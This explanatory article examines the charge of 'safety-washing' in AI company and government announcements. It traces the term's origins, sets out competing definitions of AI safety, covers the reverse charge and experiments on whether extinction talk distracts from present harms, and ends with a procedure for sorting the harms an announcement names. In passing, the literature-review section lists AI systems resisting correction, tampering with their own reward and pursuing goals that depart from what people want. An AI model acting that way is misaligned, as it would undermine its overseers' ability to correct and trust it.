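# Safety-washing in government and corporate AI announcements

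## What safety-washing means and where the term came from

In April 2022 Adept, a San Francisco start-up, announced that it was building an AI system to operate ordinary office software for workers. A user might ask for the monthly compliance report, and the system would produce it using programs such as Airtable and Tableau. Adept's launch post, which the blog entry *I called it. Adept intends to make it so* (2022) quotes at length, described this product as "the most practical and safest path to general intelligence". Adept did not say which risks it had in mind. The only harm it mentioned nearby was bias, which it expected to handle more easily because its models had a narrower job than giant models that write text or make decisions on their own.

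Safety-washing (also spelled safetywashing) means misleading an audience about how far a product, policy or organisation makes AI safer. Companies and governments can both do it without lying, since a true statement can still mislead. A company that announces protections for children who use its chatbot, and doesn't mention human extinction, is not safety-washing if its readers understand that the announcement is about children.

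Much of the disagreement arises because "safety" can refer to many kinds of harm. Product safety means protecting users and bystanders from a product's ordinary harms, such as bad advice, abusive content or harm to children. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death, and some laws define that scale with a number. An existential risk is a catastrophic risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People who worry about the larger harms are mostly thinking of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many of them work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.

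### Greenwashing and ethics washing

The word copies "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986. He was writing about hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, saved on laundry, and did little about their more serious environmental effects. De Freitas Netto, Sobral and colleagues (2020), in *Concepts and forms of greenwashing*, reviewed a decade of academic work on the practice and found many competing definitions. Two ideas recur in them. One is selective disclosure, where a firm publishes its good environmental news and holds back the bad. The other is decoupling, where a firm makes statements that satisfy its critics and then takes no concrete action, or fails to keep the commitments it made. Both have close relatives in AI. (So does "AI washing", which Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*,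 defines as exaggerating a product's use of AI, a different matter from exaggerating its safety.)

Critics of technology policy spoke of "ethics-washing" some years before "safety" became the contested word. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Wagner objected that companies and policy makers had begun to offer ethics as a soft substitute for law. He describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had by then received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, for which she blamed the British government.

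A year later the charge came from inside a government project. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, sat on the 52-member expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", or things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Metzinger was disappointed with the result, and AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* presents the episode as a lesson in industry lobbying. Yet in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. The two judgments are compatible, as he recognized, because even the best guidelines available can overstate what they achieve.

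Critics can also take the accusation too far. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) pairs ethics washing with the opposite fault of treating ethics as worthless because companies have abused the word. Critics could dismiss safety for the same reason.

### Scholl's post

Adam Scholl brought the suffix "-washing" to AI safety on 1 July 2022, in a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many writers take existential risk from AI seriously. *Safetywashing* opens with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California that belongs to the oil company Chevron. Scholl writes that Chevron spent little on maintaining the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. He took this from a book hostile to Chevron, and said in a footnote that he would not be stunned to find the claim misleading.

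*Chevron Does*, a Los Angeles Times report from the time of the campaign, bears him out in part. It says the company had fenced off two acres at its refinery for the El Segundo Blue butterfly, and that the preserve featured in one of six commercials in a campaign that cost $4.4 million a year. Chevron also said it had spent some $137 million on environmental projects at its refineries in 1987, about thirty times the yearly advertising budget. Chevron looks like a company that only talks if the commercials are compared with the preserve alone, but not if they are compared with all its environmental spending. Scholl left out the more damaging fact that, while the butterfly commercial was on the air, Chevron agreed to pay $1.5 million in penalties for illegally dumping pollutants into Santa Monica Bay from that same refinery. "We're not perfect, but we're trying," a Chevron manager told the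 paper, adding that the lawsuit took nothing away from the good news, though a critic of selective disclosure would answer that viewers got only the good news.

Scholl guessed that the hotel signs do a little net good despite being greenwashing, and he was sure that some of the people who put them up earnestly care. But alignment was attracting more money and attention every year, and he worried that this gave people a growing incentive to present their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were. He proposed the word so that people would notice this sooner.

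His one example from AI was a company that had recently launched with the aim of training transformers (the type of neural network behind modern language models) to use every API in the world. An API is an interface through which one program gives instructions to another. The company called its work the "safest path to general intelligence". He did not name the company, but the aim and the wording are Adept's.

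As Scholl understood Adept's case, the product would collect feedback about what people want, and software that can use every API could more easily act in the physical world, which people often wish AI could do. He guessed that the project would do more harm than good to the prospects of safe general intelligence, but admitted that he had talked to nobody at the company, knew only the text on its website, and might be missing something. He left out the argument from narrow scope, which is probably Adept's best.

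In its own press release, by contrast, Adept called the product "a practical path to general intelligence", without "safest", and presented the ability to act as the next advance in what AI can do. Adept explained that models like GPT-3 could write but could not take actions in the digital world, and David Luan, the chief executive, said that true general intelligence would need models that can. An investor on Adept's board looked forward to "pushing the frontier of generally capable models". Together, the two texts make it hard to believe that safety was the reason for the design, though they don't prove that the design was unsafe. Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024) reported that Luan and four other co-founders left for Amazon in June 2024, and that Amazon also licensed Adept's technology.

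Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. A commenter under his post remembered hearing "safety-washing" often while working on AI ethics in 2018, when it seemed well known in that community. Scholl replied that he had searched LessWrong and Google before writing and had not found much. The commenter thought most of those conversations had been on Twitter and perhaps Slack, but gave no example. The recollection is plausible, since people were using "ethics-washing" that same year, but nothing in the exchange confirms it. *Safety Washing*, a later paper on language models, says it introduces the phrase, which it defines as the systematic overestimation of a model's safety by current tests.

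### Vaintrob's list

On 13 January 2023 Lizka Vaintrob published *Beware safety-washing* (2023) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. She found Scholl's post only after drafting her own, which is longer and more practical. A company that builds powerful AI and wants to overstate its concern for safety might, she wrote, do any of these things:

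- choose whichever approach to safety is convenient for it, and concentrate on that;
- say "safety" when it means other qualities that the public might like in an AI system, such as being unbiased or not hateful;
- set up or enlarge a safety team and feature it in the media, but give it little power;
- spread the idea that concerns about AI safety are crazy.

The last item fits badly with the others because a company that ridicules safety concerns is trying to reduce the demand for safety, which it can do without claiming to have provided any.

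Vaintrob expected safety-washing to do four kinds of damage. First, words would lose their meaning and people would lose track of what matters, like someone who wants to help the climate and decides to start with towels. Second, people who misunderstand what a company does may work for it or fund it when they would otherwise have stayed away. Third, a false sense of security would lead people to do less to reduce the danger or prepare for it. Fourth, companies would have less incentive to improve, since a company that already has public approval for calling itself safe gains less from the expensive work of becoming safe. Vaintrob based these predictions on an analogy with greenwashing. She said she had no time for a careful report, and she offered no cases in which a misleading AI announcement had caused any of the four.

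One reader objected that the analogy fails because anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The word could therefore become a "bludgeon" against people who merely favour a different approach. Vaintrob accepted the worry, though she doubted that the right approach to climate or to humane food was as settled as the reader implied. The objection is strongest against the first item on her list, because a laboratory's "convenient" approach may also be the one its researchers sincerely believe in, and outsiders have no agreed standard for telling the difference.

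### Three complaints that share the name

People who say "safety-washing" may be making any of three complaints, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

Critics who call an announcement safety-washing often mean that it addresses a different harm from the one its audience has in mind. The text will usually show which harm the speaker addressed. What the audience expected is harder to establish, and the critic needs evidence of it: whom the speaker was addressing, what the speaker had said about catastrophe before, and, best of all, what readers took the announcement to mean. The word "safety" is not enough evidence by itself. *Brainrot* (2026), which maps what AI developers and researchers treat as safety, finds that discrimination and hate speech have been a primary safety concern in generative AI all along, so a company that says "safety" and means hate speech is following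 established usage in its field. Which harms the word should cover is a separate dispute. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that both social injustice and speculative existential risk are late additions to an engineering term.

This complaint is even harder to judge when it depends on the developer's motive. In her answer to the objecting reader, Vaintrob imagined three developers who all work on reducing sexist AI output. The first hopes to learn how to control far more dangerous systems, and the second wants less sexism. The third finds AI safety too difficult, works on sexism because it is more tractable, and calls the result "safety". Vaintrob expected confusion and possible harm only from the third, but all three could publish the same press release. Judgments of Adept's launch post also depend heavily on the reader. A LessWrong reader who sees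 "safest path to general intelligence" will think of alignment and find an assurance about bias irrelevant, while an office manager choosing software might be satisfied with it.

Scholl's complaint about Adept was closer to another one, that the speaker presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety. A 2024 study of safety benchmarks, also titled *Safetywashing*, uses the word in this sense. Greater capability sometimes does improve safety (an assistant that understands instructions better will delete the wrong file less often), so it isn't enough to point out that the new system is more capable. The critic needs to show that the claimed safety gain shrinks or disappears when systems of similar capability are compared, or that the developer never measured any harm. For Adept, a useful figure would have been how often its system took actions the user did not want, compared with a rival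 system, but neither the press release nor Scholl's post gives one.

In the comments on Scholl's post, researchers debated a way to make people state such claims openly. Some had begun attaching an "X-Risk Sheet" to their papers, a questionnaire in which authors explain how their work reduces existential risk and what shows that it does more than advance capabilities. A sceptic replied that authors can find some remote way in which almost any AI paper helps, and that the sheets would pressure people to discuss safety when they had nothing to say about it. A defender answered that critics can at least attack a specific written claim, whereas a researcher can adjust a spoken one to suit each funder. Both are probably right, since the sheet makes weak arguments easier to find but someone still has to check for them.

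The remaining complaint, that a promise is empty or broken, is the same as decoupling. A critic can often show that a promise is empty by looking in its text for who must do what, by when, and who will check. Wagner set out six minimum conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously, and most of them also apply to safety. The people affected should take part early and regularly, and independent outsiders should provide oversight. The organization should be open about how it made its decisions, and it should keep a stable list of standards with reasons for choosing them. The commitment should not replace fundamental rights, and it should state how it relates to existing law, including what happens when the two conflict.

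Showing that a promise was broken requires its original wording, the date it fell due, and an act that contradicts it. Exceptions written into the promise count in the speaker's favour, as does a deadline that has not yet passed. The third item on Vaintrob's list, a well-publicised safety team with little power, is among the hardest cases to prove from outside. Outsiders can confirm from a press release that the team exists, but usually only insiders know whether it has ever delayed a product or received the staff and computing power it asked for.

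## Which meaning of "safety" sets the standard

When critics accuse a company or government of safety-washing because its announcement leaves out catastrophe, their reasoning usually goes like this:

1. The audience takes "safety" to cover catastrophic risk.
2. The announcement has no catastrophic-risk content, which means that it neither names a catastrophic harm nor describes a measure aimed at one.
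3. The audience therefore credits the speaker with reducing a danger that the speaker has done nothing about.

Anyone can check the second step by reading the announcement. The third step assumes that readers won't notice the omission, though critics rarely state this assumption. A reader who hopes a "safety" announcement will have news about extinction risk, and finds only parental controls, may be annoyed instead of reassured. But most of the dispute is over the first step, because people who work on AI disagree about what "safety" covers and what it ought to cover.

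Opinion polls are of limited help in establishing what an audience understands by "safety". In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares how three groups responded to it. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters in July 2023, 70% agreed. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, as did 93% of 89 people surveyed before a public event at Harvard. Because the statement explicitly mentions extinction, these responses show what people think about extinction rather than what they take "safety" to mean. A voter can fear extinction and still assume that a chatbot's new safety features are there to stop scams. The differences between the groups do suggest that critics who refer to "the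 audience" should specify which audience they mean.

### Three conceptions of AI safety

Two philosophers have tried to sort the meanings out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe three ways of deciding which research belongs to the field:

- On the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on bias, privacy and misinformation qualifies, and so does work on extinction.
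- On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems.
- On the Engineering Conception, a project belongs to the field so far as it uses the methods of safety engineering, whose practitioners look for ways an engineered system could cause harm, estimate how likely each one is, and reduce the total risk.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but often talk and act as if the Catastrophic Conception were true. Wikipedia's editors define AI safety as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, and add that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. The organisers of the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss technical work, say they created it above all because powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest danger civilisation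 has ever faced. However, an influential 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues covered unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed systems, with no minimum size of harm. A critic therefore has decent evidence that many insiders take "safety" to mean preventing catastrophe, but this evidence doesn't show how people outside the field understand the word.

After discussing how people use the word "safety", Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of safety would be best to have. They want one that explains what the field's typical research programmes have in common and helps to reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

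On the first purpose, they point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers study whether a model withstands hostile inputs, or what happens inside it when it answers, and their methods are much the same whether the eventual harm is large or small. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because both were in the text it learned from. Restricting the definition to catastrophe would exclude much of the work that everyone counts as AI safety, and restricting it to engineering would exclude theoretical work, such as the study of whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power whatever their goals. A definition looser than the Safety Conception would admit projects that have nothing to do with harm, and nothing would unite the work it covered.

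Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue about the second purpose by comparing imaginary research communities. In one, people rank projects purely by how much harm they expect each to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing harm. In another, people rank projects by their contribution to preventing future catastrophes. The second community automatically ranks work on present or smaller harms lower and keeps the experts on those harms out of policy discussions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect it to lose ideas that would have helped with catastrophes too. It also rewards researchers for how they describe their work. If two teams ran similar experiments on a current model, only the one that talked about future systems would count as doing safety research.

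One objection to the broad concept is that it would take resources away from work on catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that such work would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it would not.

The reply is fair as far as it goes, but it relies heavily on the imaginary community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that its members rank projects by expected harm prevented, so it prevents harm well. Real organisations that adopt the broad label might use it to pick whichever harm is easiest to work on, like the developer in Vaintrob's example who switched to working on sexist output because alignment was too hard. Nobody has shown whether a broader definition would lead them to choose projects by expected harm prevented or by ease.

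Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue about what a research field should include. Even a good argument for including bias research doesn't show what readers of a press release believed, which someone judging safety-washing also needs to know. It does give a company a respectable reason to file its work on bias under "safety". But the Safety Conception can also count against a company. If "safety" covers every harm, a developer that calls its whole system safe is also making a claim about catastrophe, and a paragraph about bias doesn't support that claim. Adept's phrase "safest path to general intelligence" has this problem, but an announcement of "new safety features for teenagers" does not.

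The Engineering Conception can be stricter than either of the others, depending on who holds it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that developers could profess a commitment to safety while ignoring research on how AI fits into society, because such research isn't engineering. But system safety engineers study managers' attitudes, political processes and the licensing of staff along with the machinery. Dobbe (2025) writes from that tradition in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report, which is a survey by 96 experts that concentrates on technical remedies. He argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them, and that nobody can build it into a model alone. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. By that standard, almost any claim that a frontier model is safe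 would fail, however many catastrophes the developer had listed.

### What researchers publish as AI safety

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) classified mostly peer-reviewed research to find out what "AI safety" covers in practice. They searched two large databases of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus, for titles, abstracts and keywords that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers from the databases and another 117 from following citations from 11 influential works. They discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383 to read and classify.

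They sorted the papers by the source of risk and found eight kinds. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, the errors and odd cases in data that make a model misclassify things. After that, in falling order, came:

- poor monitoring, including models whose workings nobody can see;
- systems built to the wrong requirements;
- weak control, which includes systems whose goals depart from what people want;
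- unsafe exploration, where a system that learns by trial and error tries something dangerous;
- adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts an input to fool the system;
- conditions that change after training;
- undesirable behaviour, such as a system resisting correction or tampering with its own reward.

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk fell into the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older safety practice of fields like aviation. They argue that equating it with existential risk may shut out researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the extinction scenarios resist safety measures in general. They say they don't mean to belittle research on existential risk.

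The count is skewed away from existential risk, as they partly acknowledge. They left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and most papers that had not been peer reviewed. Their search for "robust" also brought in much work on reliable classification, including some by researchers who may never have thought of themselves as working in "AI safety". The requirement of a safety motive will have removed some of this work. The proportions are therefore unreliable, but the count still shows that a large body of peer-reviewed work on making AI safe has no particular connection with extinction.

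That supports a company that uses "safety" to mean reliability more than one that uses it to mean fairness. None of the eight groups is about discrimination, although privacy violations and breaches of ethical principles appear under monitoring, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mention bias in their discussion. The usage that *Brainrot* documented better supports calling fairness work "safety".

### "Existential safety" as another name

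The reader who warned Vaintrob that "safety-washing" could become a "bludgeon" was thinking of researchers who lead teams fixing today's AI systems but find the arguments for extinction risk flimsy. These researchers still think AI could be highly dangerous, with harms ranging from more sexism to large numbers of deaths from faulty weapons or medical software. The reader shared this view, and thought such people are making AI safer yet could be accused of safety-washing. The reader also argued that bias work is safety work on anyone's definition, since a developer who hopes to make future AI harmless had better learn to make today's AI harmless.

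Vaintrob agreed with that last point but still wanted to distinguish developers by their motives. She had suggested in her post that people who mean safety from extinction could say "existential safety", a partial remedy that the reader liked.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has also pushed for similar wording. He wrote in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had been trying for about five years to replace "long-term AI risk" and "long-term AI safety" with "AI x-risk" and "AI x-safety" (the "x" stands for "existential"). *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which he wrote with David Krueger, uses the phrase in its title and examines how AI could lead to human extinction and which research might make that less likely. Vaintrob wanted to prevent confusion between harms, while Critch objected to "long-term" because it suggests a distant problem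 that people can put off. He also wanted a cause that people could support without belonging to effective altruism or any other small movement. For audiences who don't know the word "existential", he recommends "large scale risk".

If speakers adopted the term "existential safety", the first step of the critics' argument would be much easier. A company that promised existential safety and delivered a hate-speech filter could not claim to have kept its promise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would object to part of the plan, since they reject a separate discipline for existential risk under any name. But their argument gives no reason against naming a harm precisely, which speakers can do without setting up a separate discipline for it.

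A precise name wouldn't end safety-washing. Another commenter under Vaintrob's post claimed that "existential safety washing" was already happening, and that the mere existence of safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI had placated people worried about extinction. The commenter offered no evidence about what the teams had achieved, but the complaint makes sense, and it doesn't depend on any ambiguity in the word "safety".

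### The opposite charge

Other critics make the reverse accusation, that companies talk about catastrophe to avoid responsibility for harms they are causing now. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "safety-washing" in this sense. They warn that if everyone agrees that safety is about future catastrophes, developers can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. An essayist in the science magazine Undark similarly asks why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the call to worry about extinction, and suggests that warning of a hypothetical threat is far easier for them than dealing with immediate harms.

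The journal *Nature* took a similar position in a 2023 editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Its editors compared the talk to a magician's sleight of hand and said it helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. In a reply, *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He says *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to put the risk from AI anywhere near that low when leading scientists in the field disagree with them. He also asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.

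Price argues persuasively that catastrophe deserves attention. He does much less to answer the accusation about motives, because a company can use even a real danger to deflect scrutiny.

#### Redefined terms

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, makes a more detailed version of the opposite charge. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) accuses AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but discarded its meaning.

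In the older practice, as they describe it, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a technology, and analysts turn that decision into a threshold. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers also grade protective systems by how often they may fail when needed, from between 1% and 10% of the time at the lowest level to between 0.001% and 0.01% at the highest. The developer then writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment.

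Frontier safety frameworks are policies in which developers set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that these frameworks get the order of safety assessment backwards. They object that Google DeepMind's framework refers to a robustness target based on a safety case, when a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target somebody else has already set. They also criticise "affirmative cases", which they cite from Anthropic's policy, where a developer argues that its models will not undermine safety measures or cause "large-scale catastrophe". The policy doesn't define or quantify these terms. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed as well. In computer security it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect and withstand it, but AI developers use it for probing a model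 for harmful output.

As a result, according to Khlaaf and Myers West, companies now decide how much risk the public should bear, a decision that in a democracy belongs to elected representatives and regulators. They fear the consequences most in defence, where officials responsible for managing risk could hear "safety case", assume that a system meets military standards, and approve it when it has only a "veneer of safety".

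This critique starts with a stronger point than most charges of safety-washing. "Safety case" has an established meaning in defence and nuclear engineering, and a procurement officer could reasonably expect a supplier to respect it. The claim that companies have weakened thresholds is harder to establish, because it requires an older threshold for the same system, and Khlaaf and Myers West themselves complain that nobody has set one for general-purpose AI. Their case is better for military uses, where standards already existed. They report that Task Force Lima, a US Defense Department group that studied how to evaluate such models, tested general capabilities instead of starting from traditional safety practice. But they don't trace any particular approval to a misunderstanding of the redefined terms.

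Khlaaf and Myers West quote no reply from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. A defender of the companies might say that a traditional safety case is impossible for a general-purpose model because it has no single use or environment. Khlaaf and Myers West would accept the premise but draw the opposite conclusion, because they think governments should treat AI the way aviation authorities treat aircraft. Those authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements, never "vehicles" in general.

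#### Protection for incumbents

Some critics say that the big companies talk about safety because they want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The newsletter AI Central made this accusation in September 2026, using the term "regulatory capture" where others might say safety-washing. After six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September, the newsletter argued that they already had the internal controls the accord describes. It said that if Congress later made the accord law, these companies would comply from the first day, while makers of openly available models would have to pay to catch up. AI Central also reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has called the companies' safety campaign a "moat" strategy, meaning that it keeps competitors out.

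AI Central is an opinionated newsletter and does not estimate what compliance would cost. The motive it describes is plausible, and companies in other industries have welcomed rules that hurt their competitors more. But a voluntary accord imposes no costs on rivals, so the accusation depends on a law that does not exist. The newsletter also reports that OpenAI opposed California's safety bills before changing its position, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to seek protective regulation. It adds that Anthropic's chief executive had just asked for slower development and for outside evaluators inside the companies, which would burden Anthropic too.

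The accusation also seems to conflict with *Nature*'s. The journal's editors say that talk of catastrophe weakens the case for regulation, while AI Central says it leads to regulation. Both could be right about different rules, since a company may welcome a law that binds its rivals but fight one that binds itself. A critic can test this by checking who would have to obey a given proposal. A rule that applies only to the largest models affects the incumbents first. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed such a bill in 2024, partly because he thought it overlooked the dangers of smaller models.

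### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Both *Nature*'s editors and the Undark essayist assume that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. Politicians have said the same. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee called apocalyptic warnings exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation, though the committee wouldn't rule out catastrophe.

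Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote the claim out as a formal argument so that they could examine each part. On their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while they argue for regulating themselves;
- it leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks;
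- it leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

A second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, they asked whether it is happening, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone if it did.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. They agree that executives are prominent in the AI debate, but note that executives have long been prominent in policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. They accept that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but deny that existential risk is the reason for it. They also note that Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes in the same period that he vetoed the bill on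 catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.

Swoboda and colleagues are least convincing about how companies frame the debate. Their first example is that Google's chief executive publicly called biased output from the company's image generator "unacceptable", which does show a company responding to a present harm. Their other example is a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff warning regulators about risks. They infer that OpenAI prefers to suppress discussion of all harms, but a company could easily restrict its employees in this way while its executives gave speeches about the distant future.

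On the second premise, they argue that attention isn't a fixed quantity and that worry about one kind of risk can spread to others. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, one approach to current harms is to remove biased and toxic text from training data, which someone focused on existential risk might consider useless. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

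Much of their evidence shows that people kept caring about present harms as talk of extinction grew. They cite steady or rising search interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it. This rules out a collapse of interest but not distraction, because interest in ethics might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. An experiment can test for distraction, at least in individual readers.

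*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people in total. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through an online survey platform, balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They assigned participants to groups that read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

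Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how large the impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. These are the differences that Hoes and Gilardi found for immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study and scale | Change after reading about existential risk | Adjusted p-value |
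|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers conventionally want a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-value because they were testing 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and a few would fall below 0.05 by luck.

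Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction from the distraction claim, and the only one that clearly passes the test is an increase in concern. The headlines did change views on existential risk as intended, since people who read about it rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing it on the five-point scale. Participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

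The exception is the drop in perceived impact in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold. It did not reappear in the larger Study 3, but that study had no British participants, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible. Hoes and Gilardi call the results on immediate harms mixed and say they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more careful than their title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" distract from present ones.

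*Nature*'s editors were worried about investment and regulation, and a survey in which people read five headlines can't measure how a minister divides a budget or whom a legislative committee invites. Similarly, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can hide documented social and environmental harms. A critic who wants to accuse a particular company of using extinction as a cover would do better to look for a present harm that the company declined to fix, or a rule against that harm that it lobbied to weaken, while it was talking about the future.

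### Whose understanding counts

Before calling an announcement safety-washing, a fair judge has to state whose understanding of "safety" is the standard, and why. The reason should come from the announcement and its circumstances, not from the judge's own view of which risks matter most or a philosopher's view of how researchers ought to use the word.

If the speaker defined "safety" where readers would see it, that definition should normally set the standard. A speaker who defines it only in a technical appendix is still responsible for a headline that suggests something else. If there is no definition, the standard should depend on whom the speaker was addressing. Parents reading about a chatbot will probably think of harm to their children, while alignment researchers reading a recruitment page will think of losing control of powerful systems. A defence official who sees a supplier use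 the phrase "safety case" is entitled to expect what engineers mean by it, because the supplier chose an engineering term.

A speaker's earlier statements also matter. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. People who remember that have some reason to expect a broad safety promise from one of these companies to address catastrophe, but little reason to expect this when it announces a new parental control. A retailer that has never mentioned the subject has not created that expectation.

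Many announcements reach several audiences, and the verdict may differ between them, as it may for Adept's launch post. In such cases the judge should give a verdict for each audience. A critic who can't identify any readers with a false belief can still argue that the speaker ought to be working on catastrophic risk, but should present this as a complaint about priorities, without alleging deception.

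## Sorting the harms that an announcement names

When a critic says that an announcement ignores catastrophic risk, other people should be able to check that claim against the text. Two people can read the same page and disagree because one remembers the paragraph about hackers and the other remembers the parental controls. If they first agree on rules and then sort the passages by harm, they can at least find out which sentence they disagree about.

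### The procedure

1. Copy out every sentence, heading, bullet point and caption that contains "safe", "safer", "safely" or "safety". Leave out the website's menus and topic tags. Decide before starting whether related words such as "safeguard" count.
2. For each passage, write down the harm, who would suffer it, how large it would be, and the route by which AI would bring it about. Leave a blank wherever the speaker gives no answer.
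3. If the passage names no harm, find the nearest place where the speaker explains what the same measure is for, and use the harm named there.
4. Assign the passage to catastrophic risk, product safety, fairness and rights, security, or unspecified. If it names harms of two kinds, enter it under both and say so.
5. List separately any harm that the speaker names elsewhere in the announcement without using the word "safety".
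6. Report how many passages fall in each category, and their share of the total.
7. Give the text and the rules to a second reader who has not seen the results, and publish the disagreements.

The "fairness and rights" category covers bias, discrimination, privacy and unequal treatment by AI systems. "Security" covers break-ins, theft and sabotage involving computer systems, data or AI models. A statement like "We take safety seriously" goes under "unspecified" unless the speaker says somewhere what taking it seriously involves.

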